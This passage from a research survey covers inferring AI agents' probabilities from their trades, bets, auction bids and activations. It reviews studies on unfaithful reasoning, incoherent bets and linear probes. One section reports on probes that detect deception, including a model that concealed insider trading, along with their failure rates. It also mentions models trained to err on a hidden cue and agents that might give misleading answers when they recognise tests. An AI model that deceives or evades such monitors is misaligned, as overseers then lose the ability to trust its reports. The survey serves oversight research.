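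This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model wrote its plan and its bid in the same response and could have copied the number. The models also knew their valuations from the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether a plan would reveal a private forecast. If a trading agent wrote "I will offer $0.61" and then did so, the match would be weak evidence too.

The plans were a poorer guide to why the models bid as they did. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues explained in the prompt that a bid determines whether a bidder wins but not what it pays. The average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the point. In another, they told the models to consider the worst case for each bid. The share of plans that did so rose from 2% to 43%, but the average error hardly changed. The keywords may have missed some relevant reasoning, though the language model that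 checked the plans also found that few explained why bidding one's valuation is safe. More generally, a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe what produced the answer.

A model's stated plan can still help an observer choose which bidding rule to invert. Many of the models planned to bid a little below their valuation to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o stated such a plan about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

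Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, usually bid its exact valuation. But in 145 plans, most of them written after an unusual description of the rules, it worked out the best strategy for a first-price auction instead. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two-thirds of one's valuation, so a model with a valuation of $36 would bid $24. An observer who knew only the auction's real rules would mistake the $24 for the valuation, but if they had also read the plan, they could multiply the bid by 1.5 to recover the $36.

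## Whether a language model's statements and bets express one belief

Every method so far assumes that the agent has a single probability to recover. Suppose the New York agent acts on 70% when it sets its quotes, on 60% when it chooses between two bets, and on 80% when it writes a forecast for a customer. Inverting its quotes, offering it side bets and asking it for a forecast could then all work perfectly and still give three different answers.

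### Criteria for a belief

Sceptics such as Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan tend to argue that a language model knows nothing because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, and people came to track the truth partly because that helped them reproduce. A model might likewise predict text better by tracking which statements are true. This shows only that a model could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that current models may have none.

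Interpretationists, by contrast, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. What happens inside the system doesn't matter. Smolin and Wilder base their experiments on this idea but don't commit to it as a theory of belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs inside the model, partly because a model can't receive the money from a bet or scoring rule. They also thought models did too little for anyone to find stable beliefs in their behaviour. That was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, when AI agents trade for weeks at a time.

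They propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as a belief, and each is a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of probability and doesn't change when someone rewords the question.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

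An agent's forecast can be inferred from its trades only if the agent uses that forecast when trading, so this matters more for inference than coherence or uniformity. Those two properties affect whether a probability inferred from one task will predict what the agent does in another.

### Models that bet against their own forecasts

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models bet in line with their stated confidence. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open-weight models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

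The researchers first checked that the models understood the task. They told each model that the market probability of a fair coin landing heads was 25% or 75%, and asked it to bet some of its $100. In some versions it had to maximise its expected money, and in others the expected logarithm of its money. Six of the seven models always bet on the right side. The seventh, Gemma 2 9B, chose the wrong side in two of the four versions.

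The main test used 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. Each model gave its confidence without seeing anyone else's forecast. It then saw the site's probability, presented as a market price, and had to bet. For example, a model that gave 60% should have bet on the event at a price of 45%. No model bet on the side implied by its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time.

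Each model usually took the same side of a bet whether it was maximising money or the logarithm of money, with a correlation of about 0.9, so the bets weren't random.

Better-calibrated models didn't bet more consistently. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Across the seven models, the correlation between calibration and consistent betting ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on how Pal and colleagues measured confidence and which goal they set. Seven models are too few to distinguish these correlations from zero, but the results give no reason to trust a model's bets just because its forecasts are well calibrated.

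### Deference, poor measurement or no single belief

The models received the market price only when they bet, so their probability estimates may have changed at that point. But moving partway towards the price can't explain a bet on the wrong side. A model that starts at 60%, receives a price of 45% and moves to 50% should still buy, because its estimate is still above the price.

Two other kinds of deference could explain it. A model might accept the price completely, see no advantage in either side, and pick one arbitrarily because the prompt requires a bet. Or it might treat the price as independent evidence. If it starts from even odds, has evidence that points to 60% and then sees a market at 70%, Bayes' rule gives 78%, so it should buy even though its original forecast was below the price. Treating the price as independent would be a mistake if the Metaculus forecasters had already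 used the same evidence.

Poor measurement probably explains some of the gap. In one version, Pal and colleagues asked the model whether an event would happen and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to answering "T" rather than "F". A model that thinks an event is 30% likely should almost always answer "F", so this method might put its confidence near zero. If the market price were 20%, the model would sensibly bet on the event, but the researchers would count the bet as inconsistent.

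This doesn't explain why models also bet against probabilities they had written out as numbers. Across all the study's experiments, written probabilities were much better calibrated than those from the "T" or "F" method but matched the models' actions less well.

The prompt's wording may also have contributed. The coin prompt gave an example bet on each side, but the sample prompt for the Metaculus questions gave only an example bet on "Yes". A model that copied that example would look consistent across bets while ignoring its forecast.

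Pal and colleagues think poor measurement and unstable beliefs are both likely causes. Their experiment can't separate the two or rule out deference. A better test would show the model the price before asking for either its probability or its bet.

### Bets by newer models

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) came close to that test. It covered the tournament's 104 matches in June and July 2026 and used four AI agents: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in Expert Mode. Before each match, each agent searched the web, where it could find the betting odds. It then gave its probabilities and bet up to $100 of virtual money in the same answer.

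The agents' probabilities for the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds. This suggests that the agents mostly repeated the market's probabilities, although they could also have reached similar forecasts from the same news. Their bets differed much more than their probabilities did.

| Agent | Bets | Average stake | Bets against the market favourite | Correlation of stake with confidence |
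|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73 | $21 | 58% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $27 | 36% | 0.53 |
| Gemini | 103 | $84 | 14% | 0.54 |
| Grok | 104 | $61 | 5% | 0.85 |

A bettor should care about the gap between its probability and the price, so Claude's negative correlation doesn't show that it failed to act on its beliefs. A team with a 30% chance is a good bet at $0.20, while a team with a 70% chance is a poor one at $0.72. Claude tended to stake more on outsiders that it thought were underpriced. It lost 18% of the money it staked, so it was probably wrong about many of them, but the bets could still have followed from its forecasts.

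Ding and colleagues describe Grok's staking as similar to the Kelly rule. This seems wrong, because the Kelly stake depends on the gap between probability and price, and Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with that gap. Grok mainly bet more on teams that were more likely to win. Suppose it stakes $80 of its $100 on a favourite priced at $0.75. An observer who inverts the full Kelly rule will conclude that Grok gives the team a 95% chance, even if Grok has just stated a 76% chance.

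Stakes can still contain useful information about how likely an agent is to be right. In a pilot study, Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. Each predictor started with a million imaginary coins and could stake between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Over 5,400 bets, its accuracy rose with the stake:

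| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of this pattern may come from the order of the bets. The predictors saw their results after each of four rounds, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Their average bankroll more than quadrupled before the last round, so they could also afford larger stakes by then. Comparing bets within a single round would be fairer.

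The stakes were also a poor guide to the chance of success. At even odds, a tiny stake would normally suggest a belief close to 50%, but the predictions with tiny stakes were right 74% of the time. Todasco didn't ask for probabilities, so the models may have underestimated their chances or staked too little for what they believed.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Suppose an agent can choose between an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32, each worth $8 on average. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer gamble in such a pair but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one.

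Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern in an experiment with 28 pairs of gambles. The models chose between the gambles in one conversation and set a selling price for each gamble in others, answering every question ten times. They set a higher price for the gamble they didn't choose 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% of the time at the highest. Most of these reversals were in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

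Random variation between conversations would cause only some of the disagreement. Even if one matched each choice with the prices that fitted it best, at least 27% of the choices would still disagree with the prices at the highest settings.

An observer could infer two different probabilities from these answers. If a model prices the 25% chance of $32 at $9, the price implies a probability of 28%. If it then chooses the 80% chance of $10 over that gamble, the choice implies that the riskier gamble is worth less than $8, which puts its probability below 25%. The prompt stated the probabilities, so the inconsistency was in how the models valued the gambles.

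This is less of a problem for event contracts that all pay $1, because the agent doesn't have to weigh a better chance against a larger prize. It matters more for an agent that bids on items with very different payoffs.

### Pictures that change a choice

Irrelevant information can also affect what a model does more than what it says. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. The models made six choices about the same stock and saw its result after each, so they could gradually work out whether it was good or bad.

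Before each choice, a model saw an unrelated picture, such as a marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described what it brought to mind. After the choice and the stock's result, the model gave the probability that the stock was good. Models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. The stated probabilities hardly changed and stayed close to the correct ones. The pictures still affected choices when Zheng told the models to base their decisions on their latest probability estimate, though less for the GPT-5.4 models than for the older ones.

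The pictures only partly explain why the models' choices departed from their beliefs. The stock is worth more than the bond on average only if it has at least an 80% chance of being good. A model that knew the correct probabilities and maximised its expected payoff would choose the stock about 21% of the time. These models chose it 46% of the time, so an observer who assumed they were maximising expected payoff would often infer far too high a probability.

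The order of the questions may explain why the pictures seemed not to change the model's beliefs. In the main experiment, the model made its choice and saw a new result before it gave its probability, so the picture's effect may have faded by then. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, both the probabilities and the choices changed.

### Stated beliefs and exact answers

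In games with known rules, researchers can calculate what a player should believe. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, did this for Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 of its stated beliefs with two exact calculations, one that used only the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions.

The model gave the weakest class of hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions. When it revised its beliefs, the changes were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06).

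For inversion, the accuracy of these beliefs matters less than whether the model's bets follow them.

*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tests whether the stated beliefs of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models are accurate and whether the models act on them in games with hidden information. On a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap, the stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away from the correct ones. Giving every possibility the same probability would have scored about 0.35, so the models did only modestly better. Where the models' actions responded to the state of the game, Qwen's and Mistral's actions agreed with their stated beliefs more than chance would predict, by margins of 0.19 and 0.17. OLMo's margin was −0.04. The models gave their beliefs and chose their actions in separate calls, so differences in wording could account for some of the disagreement.

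A model can fail to act on even a simple, correct belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in 2025, correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction on a grid and then tried to move that way. The cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Dutch books and money pumps

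A Dutch book, the trap de Finetti described, is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A money pump is a similar trap based on preferences. In Gustafsson's (2022) example, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If they start with A, they will swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a small sum to get A back. They end up with A again, but with less money.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Alina Chadwick and colleagues constructed Dutch books from language models' inconsistent probabilities and money pumps from their circular preferences. These exploits show that no fixed set of probabilities or preferences could have produced all of a model's answers. They don't show that the model has no beliefs, since people also give inconsistent answers.

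Models have done better on other tests of preferences. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models mostly avoided the circular preferences that make money pumps possible. Andrews also cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets with almost perfect consistency, but each decision involved only two goods, and there weren't many decisions in which the model could contradict itself.

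Andrews's method replaces a list of separate checks with one complete check. For probabilities, a computer program searches for the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit. If that profit is zero, at least one set of consistent probabilities fits all of the answers, so no other check of the same answers could find a contradiction. If it is positive, its size measures how inconsistent the answers are, and a developer could train the model to reduce it. The method doesn't use the actual outcomes, so it can't measure whether a consistent forecast is accurate.

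Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked in separate conversations about 14 outcomes for the next day. In one especially inconsistent case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. At those prices, a trader could buy contracts on the first two outcomes for a total of $0.7833 and sell a contract on the third for $0.8167. The payouts would cancel, leaving a profit of about 3.3 cents on three contracts, or 1.1 cents each.

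The average guaranteed profit per $1 contract ranged from about 0.2 cents for gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. None of the newer models had a lower average than gpt-oss-120b. The guaranteed profit also equals the smallest change that would make the answers consistent, so at least one of Mistral's probabilities would typically have had to move by about 20 percentage points. The models' forecasts differed much less in accuracy.

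In further tests on gpt-oss-120b, adding an irrelevant note to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the model's answers less consistent, and some notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 outcomes at once, the profit fell almost to zero. The model could therefore give consistent probabilities but didn't when it answered each question alone. Random variation wasn't the main cause of the inconsistency, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

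Consistent probabilities and consistent preferences don't guarantee that an agent trades on what it believes. Andrews recommends a test by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that checks probabilities and preferences together. Suppose an agent divides its money between contracts on a hot day and contracts on a cool day. When the hot contract costs $0.60 and the cool one $0.40, it buys more hot contracts than cool ones. When the prices are reversed, it buys more cool ones. If the agent is cautious or neutral about risk and values money equally in any weather, the first purchase implies that it thinks a hot day has at least a 60% chance. The second implies that it thinks the chance is at most 40%, so no single belief explains both purchases.

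This is close to what someone inferring an agent's beliefs from its trades needs to know. As of August 2026, Andrews could find no published example of the test being run on a language model. Passing it would show that at least one fixed belief fits the trades, though several might fit equally well.

### What inconsistency means for inversion

Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence that capable models have something like a single belief. The number they inferred for each case predicted written probabilities and multiple-choice answers as well as decisions and bets. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

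They also found that some less capable models seemed to use the same belief in different tasks but on different scales. An observer can correct for this by learning from past contracts how an agent's written probabilities relate to those its quotes imply, much as researchers use dice to correct people's reports. This won't work if the agent also ranks events differently across tasks, for example if it gives a hot day a higher probability than rain when it writes a forecast but a lower one when it trades.

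The belief may also belong to one conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, then copied the conversation several times and asked each copy separately for its belief. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the models reasoned. A developer who wants to compare an agent's quotes with its stated probability should therefore copy the conversation after the agent has finished thinking about the event, then get the quotes from one copy and the probability from another.

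The developer can then test whether the probabilities inferred from the agent's quotes on a few hundred contracts also predict its side bets and written forecasts on the same contracts. If they predict only its later quotes, they are still useful to someone who wants to trade with the agent. But a regulator couldn't use them to show that the agent had lied to its customers, because the agent may have had a different estimate when it wrote to them.

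## Reading a probability from a model's activations

The New York agent might write 80% in a forecast for a customer and then set its quotes as though the chance of a hot day were 70%. Its developer can try to read the 70% from the model's activations when it sets those quotes, by training a probe to predict it. The probe may add little to the stated probability if the model is capable and has no reason to misreport. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief they inferred from many answers.

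### Building a probe

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. In the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, each list has 4,096 numbers. To build a probe, the developer asks the agent to price a few thousand contracts and saves the activations from one layer at the last token before each quote. By then the model has processed all of the evidence but hasn't written a price that the probe could copy.

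The developer pairs each list of activations, h, with a training target, such as whether the event happened, and fits

log(p/(1 − p)) = w·h + c.

Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight, and c is a constant. A probe this simple has little ability to make forecasts of its own. Log-odds suit the task because they keep p between 0 and 1 and because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes a language model's belief in the same way, as a prior term plus an evidence term.

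If the target is the outcome, the developer chooses the weights that minimise log loss, as when training the unweighted pneumonia classifiers. If the target is a price, the developer can minimise the squared gap between the price's log-odds and the probe's. With 4,096 weights and 3,000 contracts, a probe could fit every training outcome perfectly even if the activations were random noise. The developer should therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on contracts from later dates than the training contracts, because contracts for the same day depend on the same weather.

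Some of the new cases should also be harder than the probe's training data. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes probes trained on clean data that gave overconfident readings on noisier data, although the model's choices stayed good. The likely cause was the probes' calibration, not the model.

### Choosing the training target

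Suppose the agent's weather feed supports a forecast of 75%, but the agent acts on 70%. It holds 44 contracts that it would like to sell, so it quotes $0.69 and $0.50. It tells customers that the chance is 80%. If the activations contain everything in the feed, and each probe fits its target perfectly, the readings will be:

| Training target | What the probe finds | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the event happened | The best forecast the activations allow | 75% |
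| The ask quote | The price, including all shading | 69% |
| The average log-odds of the two quotes | The centre of the quotes, shaded for inventory | 60% |
| The probability the agent states | What it tells customers | 80% |
| The switching price in side bets | The probability it acts on in those bets | 70% |

A probe trained on outcomes can give more accurate probabilities than the agent, because it can use evidence that the agent underweights and correct the agent's consistent mistakes. If events happen 75% of the time when the agent acts as if their probability is 70%, the probe will learn to output 75%, even if the activations contain only the agent's own estimate.

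Side bets are the best target in the table, though a probe trained on them will repeat any mistakes in the bets, including misleading choices by an agent that recognises the tests. The developer could also train the probe on quotes after removing the shading for inventory, but the accuracy of the pricing formula would then limit the probe's accuracy.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer open-ended questions about future events. Each probe predicted whether the model's own answer would prove correct. The researchers tried all 36 layers and several ways of combining activations across the response, and chose a probe on layer 21.

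On 3,020 test answers, the model was overconfident when it stated a high probability. Answers it rated about 93% likely to be correct were right 70% of the time, and those it rated about 75% likely were right only 44% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 9.3 percentage points for the stated probabilities and 4.4 for the probe.

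The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. By either measure, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time. The probe seems mainly to have corrected the scale, so these results don't show that the model privately believed 70% when it wrote 93%. A developer could make the same kind of correction without looking at any activations. In a separate test on maths problems, using a model trained to give calibrated confidence, simply rescaling the stated confidence gave slightly smaller calibration errors than using a probe.

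The results for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, are better evidence that a model's activations contain information it doesn't state. The right answer scored higher 78% of the time with the probe and 69% of the time with the stated probability. The probe kept a clear advantage after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the model's reasoning had revealed its confidence. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage was no longer statistically significant after a similar correction.

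The developer must also decide when to save the activations. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as one near the end of the response. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the test questions, with nearly the same confidence. Much of this model's forecast was apparently fixed before it wrote any reasoning. But Smolin and Wilder found that other models' beliefs changed during reasoning, so it is safest to save the activations just before the quote.

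### Evidence that networks track probabilities

A probe can find the agent's probability only if the network computes something like one. Researchers have studied this with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, only to predict the next symbol from such a process. With three hidden states, the correct probabilities form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear map from the network's activations reproduced it.

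In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in six ordinary open-weight language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them invented for the study. At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the correct probabilities. Probes trained on shuffled probabilities explained almost none.

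They also replaced the part of the activations that encoded one set of probabilities with the part that would encode another. The models' predictions for the next letter moved to match the inserted probabilities, but inserting unrelated ones didn't have this effect. This is strong evidence that the models use something in that part of the activations, though they may be using the probability of the next letter rather than that of the hidden state, since the two are related.

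In most cases, predictions made from the intermediate activations were also better than the ones the model gave. A probe trained on outcomes may therefore find a better forecast than the one the model uses.

Balcells and colleagues had chosen processes that the models could predict well. Results are weaker in more realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable with eight possible values in natural-looking text. The best probe explained 49% of the variation in the correct probabilities. It picked the right value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer.

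#### Agents trained for reward

A trading agent learns to make money as well as to predict text. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied small networks that learned only from rewards. In one task, a network saw a sign at the start of a long corridor and had to remember it to find a treasure at the other end. The best networks' memories contained about 6.5 bits of information about the correct belief, out of a possible 6.7. Across five versions of this task and another about climbing a mountain, networks whose memories held more of this information also tended to earn more reward, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.82.

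Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that had no effect on the reward. As training went on, the memories held more information about the useful variables and less about the added ones. A trading agent might likewise keep track of the probabilities that affect its profit.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a readable probability may still have no effect on what an agent does. The researchers trained transformers to predict sequences with two hidden variables, then trained them further on a task in which only one mattered. They measured how much the other variable still affected decisions by swapping histories that differed only in that variable.

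After the networks learned to imitate correct answers, probes could read the part of the unneeded variable that helped predict the next symbol, almost as well as before. But the variable's effect on decisions had fallen to 15% of its original size. Reinforcement learning that penalised departures from the original network reached the same reward and left the effect intact. So if a developer rewarded an agent for its number of trades, the agent could keep a forecast that probes could read but that hardly affected its quotes.

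#### Beliefs about other agents

Agents that trade with others may also represent their beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. Probes on many parts of the network could predict whether a statement about the milk was true. Probes on most parts did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed the statement, but those on a group in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

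When the researchers shifted the activations towards "Noor believes this, but it is false", the model's accuracy on stories with a mistaken character rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on the other stories fell from 95% to 85%. Random shifts had almost no effect. The experiment tested true-or-false beliefs, not probabilities.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work on hidden Markov models to pairs of simple agents that respond to each other. A transformer trained on their joint behaviour kept a separate set of probabilities for each agent, and linear probes explained at least 99% of the variation in both. Replacing one agent's probabilities changed the transformer's predictions almost exactly as Bayes' rule would, though not for every process tested.

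If the New York agent gives a hot day a 70% chance and its main customer gives it 85%, the agent's activations may contain both estimates. A probe trained on the agent's prices could learn a mixture of the two rather than the agent's own estimate, because both affect its quotes.

### When the output is wrong or deceptive

A probe is most useful if it stays accurate when the model's output doesn't match its estimate. In 2023, Alex Mallen and co-authors trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Linear probes, especially those on the middle layers, could usually still recover the right answer. Training the models to make errors in response to a specific cue may have made the right answer unusually easy to find.

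In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors trained probes to detect deception, using simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the probes in more realistic cases, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. The probes usually distinguished honest responses from deceptive ones, but the researchers didn't consider them reliable enough to be a strong defence.

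*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents that use tools. A probe for false statements scored a deceptive case higher than an honest one 98% of the time. But when its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 57% of the deceptive cases, and at 1% it caught only 19%. A detector with the 2% threshold's rates on trades would catch 57 of 100 deceptive trades and wrongly flag 198 of 9,900 honest ones.

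In that test, Gemini was the agent, and the researchers replayed its records through GLM-4.7-Flash to get activations. The probe therefore measured how a second model processed the records, and it couldn't have found an estimate that Gemini had kept out of its words and actions.

These detectors can also fail when the kind of lie or the wording changes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that methods that work on one type of lie often fail on another, particularly when nobody could spot the lie from the transcript alone. It also cites evidence that linear probes often fail when a statement contains "not". A developer can check for this by having the agent price one contract that pays if a day is hot and another that pays if it is not. If the probe gives 70% for the first, it should give about 30% for the second.

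Even a perfect deception probe would show only that the agent was misreporting. To learn that it was acting on a probability of 70% rather than 60%, the developer would still need a probe for the probability.

### Controls for a pricing agent

Suppose the developer has a probe that reads 70% while the New York agent sets its quotes. Three checks would help show whether the agent based its quotes on that probability.

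One test is to change the agent's inventory without changing its evidence. If the developer transfers 44 contracts into the agent's account, the quotes should fall from $0.78 and $0.61 to $0.69 and $0.50, but the probe's reading should stay at 70%. If the reading falls to 60%, the probe is following the price. For an agent bidding in a private-value auction, the developer can change the number of rivals, which should change the bid but not the reading.

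The agent must know that the change gives no information about the event. Assigning inventories at random in the training data also helps, because the probe then can't use them to predict its target.

One test of the probe is to change the evidence but not the agent's inventory. If a new forecast raises the agent's belief from 70% to 80%, its log-odds rise by 0.54. The log-odds of the probe's estimate and of both quotes should rise by the same amount, which would move the quotes to $0.86 and $0.73.

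Sarfati and colleagues checked their forecasting model this way by removing one news article at a time or adding a false one. Across 1,792 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated forecast 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article noticeably changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, and the probe's estimate still moved in the right direction 79% of the time. The model stated its new forecast in these cases and only failed to explain what had changed it, although Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector.

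A model's answers can also depend on the form of the evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares telling a model how often a coin lands heads with showing it a record of 64 tosses. When Llama-3.1-8B continued the record, its predictions moved by 0.74 points for each one-point change in the recorded rate, but by only 0.01 points for each one-point change in a rate it had been told. When the smaller models stated an estimate instead, it followed the rate they had been told and was largely unaffected by the record. In larger models, both kinds of answer depended on the same evidence. A developer should therefore vary both written forecasts and raw weather data, because the probe may pass this check with one and fail with the other.

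A probe that reads the weather feed directly would pass both of these checks even if the agent ignored the feed when it set its prices, because the probe's reading would change with the evidence but not with the inventory.

**Change the activations.** To raise the reading by δ in log-odds, the developer can add

(δ/‖w‖²) × w

to the activations, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With δ = 0.54, the reading goes from 70% to 80%. If the agent prices from this number, its quotes should rise to $0.86 and $0.73, just as they did with new evidence. With 44 contracts in its account, they should rise from $0.69 and $0.50 to $0.79 and $0.63.

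A direction that encoded the planned price rather than the probability would also move the quotes, so the developer should test other decisions. If the agent can buy at $0.50 with a bankroll of $1,000 and stakes a quarter of the Kelly bet, its stake should rise from $100 to $150. Its quotes on unrelated contracts shouldn't change, and random changes of the same size to the activations should have little effect.

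The best direction for reading a probability may not be the best one for changing it. The probe's weights partly cancel out unrelated activity, so adding them to the activations can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Balcells and colleagues avoided this by fitting a second map, from probabilities back to activations. They also found that changes in the early layers often had no lasting effect, because later layers seemed to restore the original values. If a change at one layer doesn't move the quotes, the developer should try other layers before concluding that the agent doesn't use the probability.

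### The closest existing tests

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run all three checks on an agent that sets prices, bids in auctions or bargains. Research on AI traders has mostly examined what they write. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), for example, scores the written reasoning of language models in a simulated asset market. *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model for Limit Order Books* (2026) does probe and alter the activations of a model trained on real market orders, and its authors knew of no earlier work of this kind. But that model predicts orders and doesn't trade for profit.

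Poker is closer, because players bet on hidden cards. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small transformer on two million simulated hands. Their probe's estimates of a player's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with the chances they calculated by simulation. The probe was a small neural network and worked best on the earliest layers, so it may have partly calculated the chances itself from the cards. They didn't report changing the activations to see whether the model's play changed.

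Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, came closest to running the full set of checks. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B in three games. The first was a repeated game in which two players each choose A or B, and the model had to infer how often its opponent chose each. The second was simplified three-player poker with 20 cards. The third was The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

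The probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs on four of the five quantities. To check whether the probes were making the inferences, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear model directly on the information in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probes at estimating how often the opponent chose A, which is close to a simple count. It was near chance on two harder quantities, so the language models had done part of the inference for those. Someone probing a trading agent should also train a linear model on the raw weather data and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

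Sobotka and colleagues then tried to insert beliefs by changing the activations along the directions given by the probes' weights. They compared the resulting play with how the models played when the inserted belief was true. In the repeated games, play moved towards the expected pattern in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, changing gpt-oss-20B's activations worked no better than chance. The probes' weights may have been a poor choice of direction, which could partly explain the weak results.

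They also calculated what the models would have earned by playing the best response to the probes' readings in the repeated games. This would have improved the expected payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama, the improvement would have been 96% of what was possible with exact knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models contain good information but fail to act on it. This is a warning for anyone trying to recover the belief behind an action, because the probes were trained on the true answers and their readings were often a poor guide to what the models did. This was partly because the models were biased towards the letter A, and often chose it even when the probe's reading favoured B. An agent might have a similar bias towards round prices, in which case neither its quotes nor an accurate probe would reveal a probability that explained its behaviour.

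### Describing activations in words

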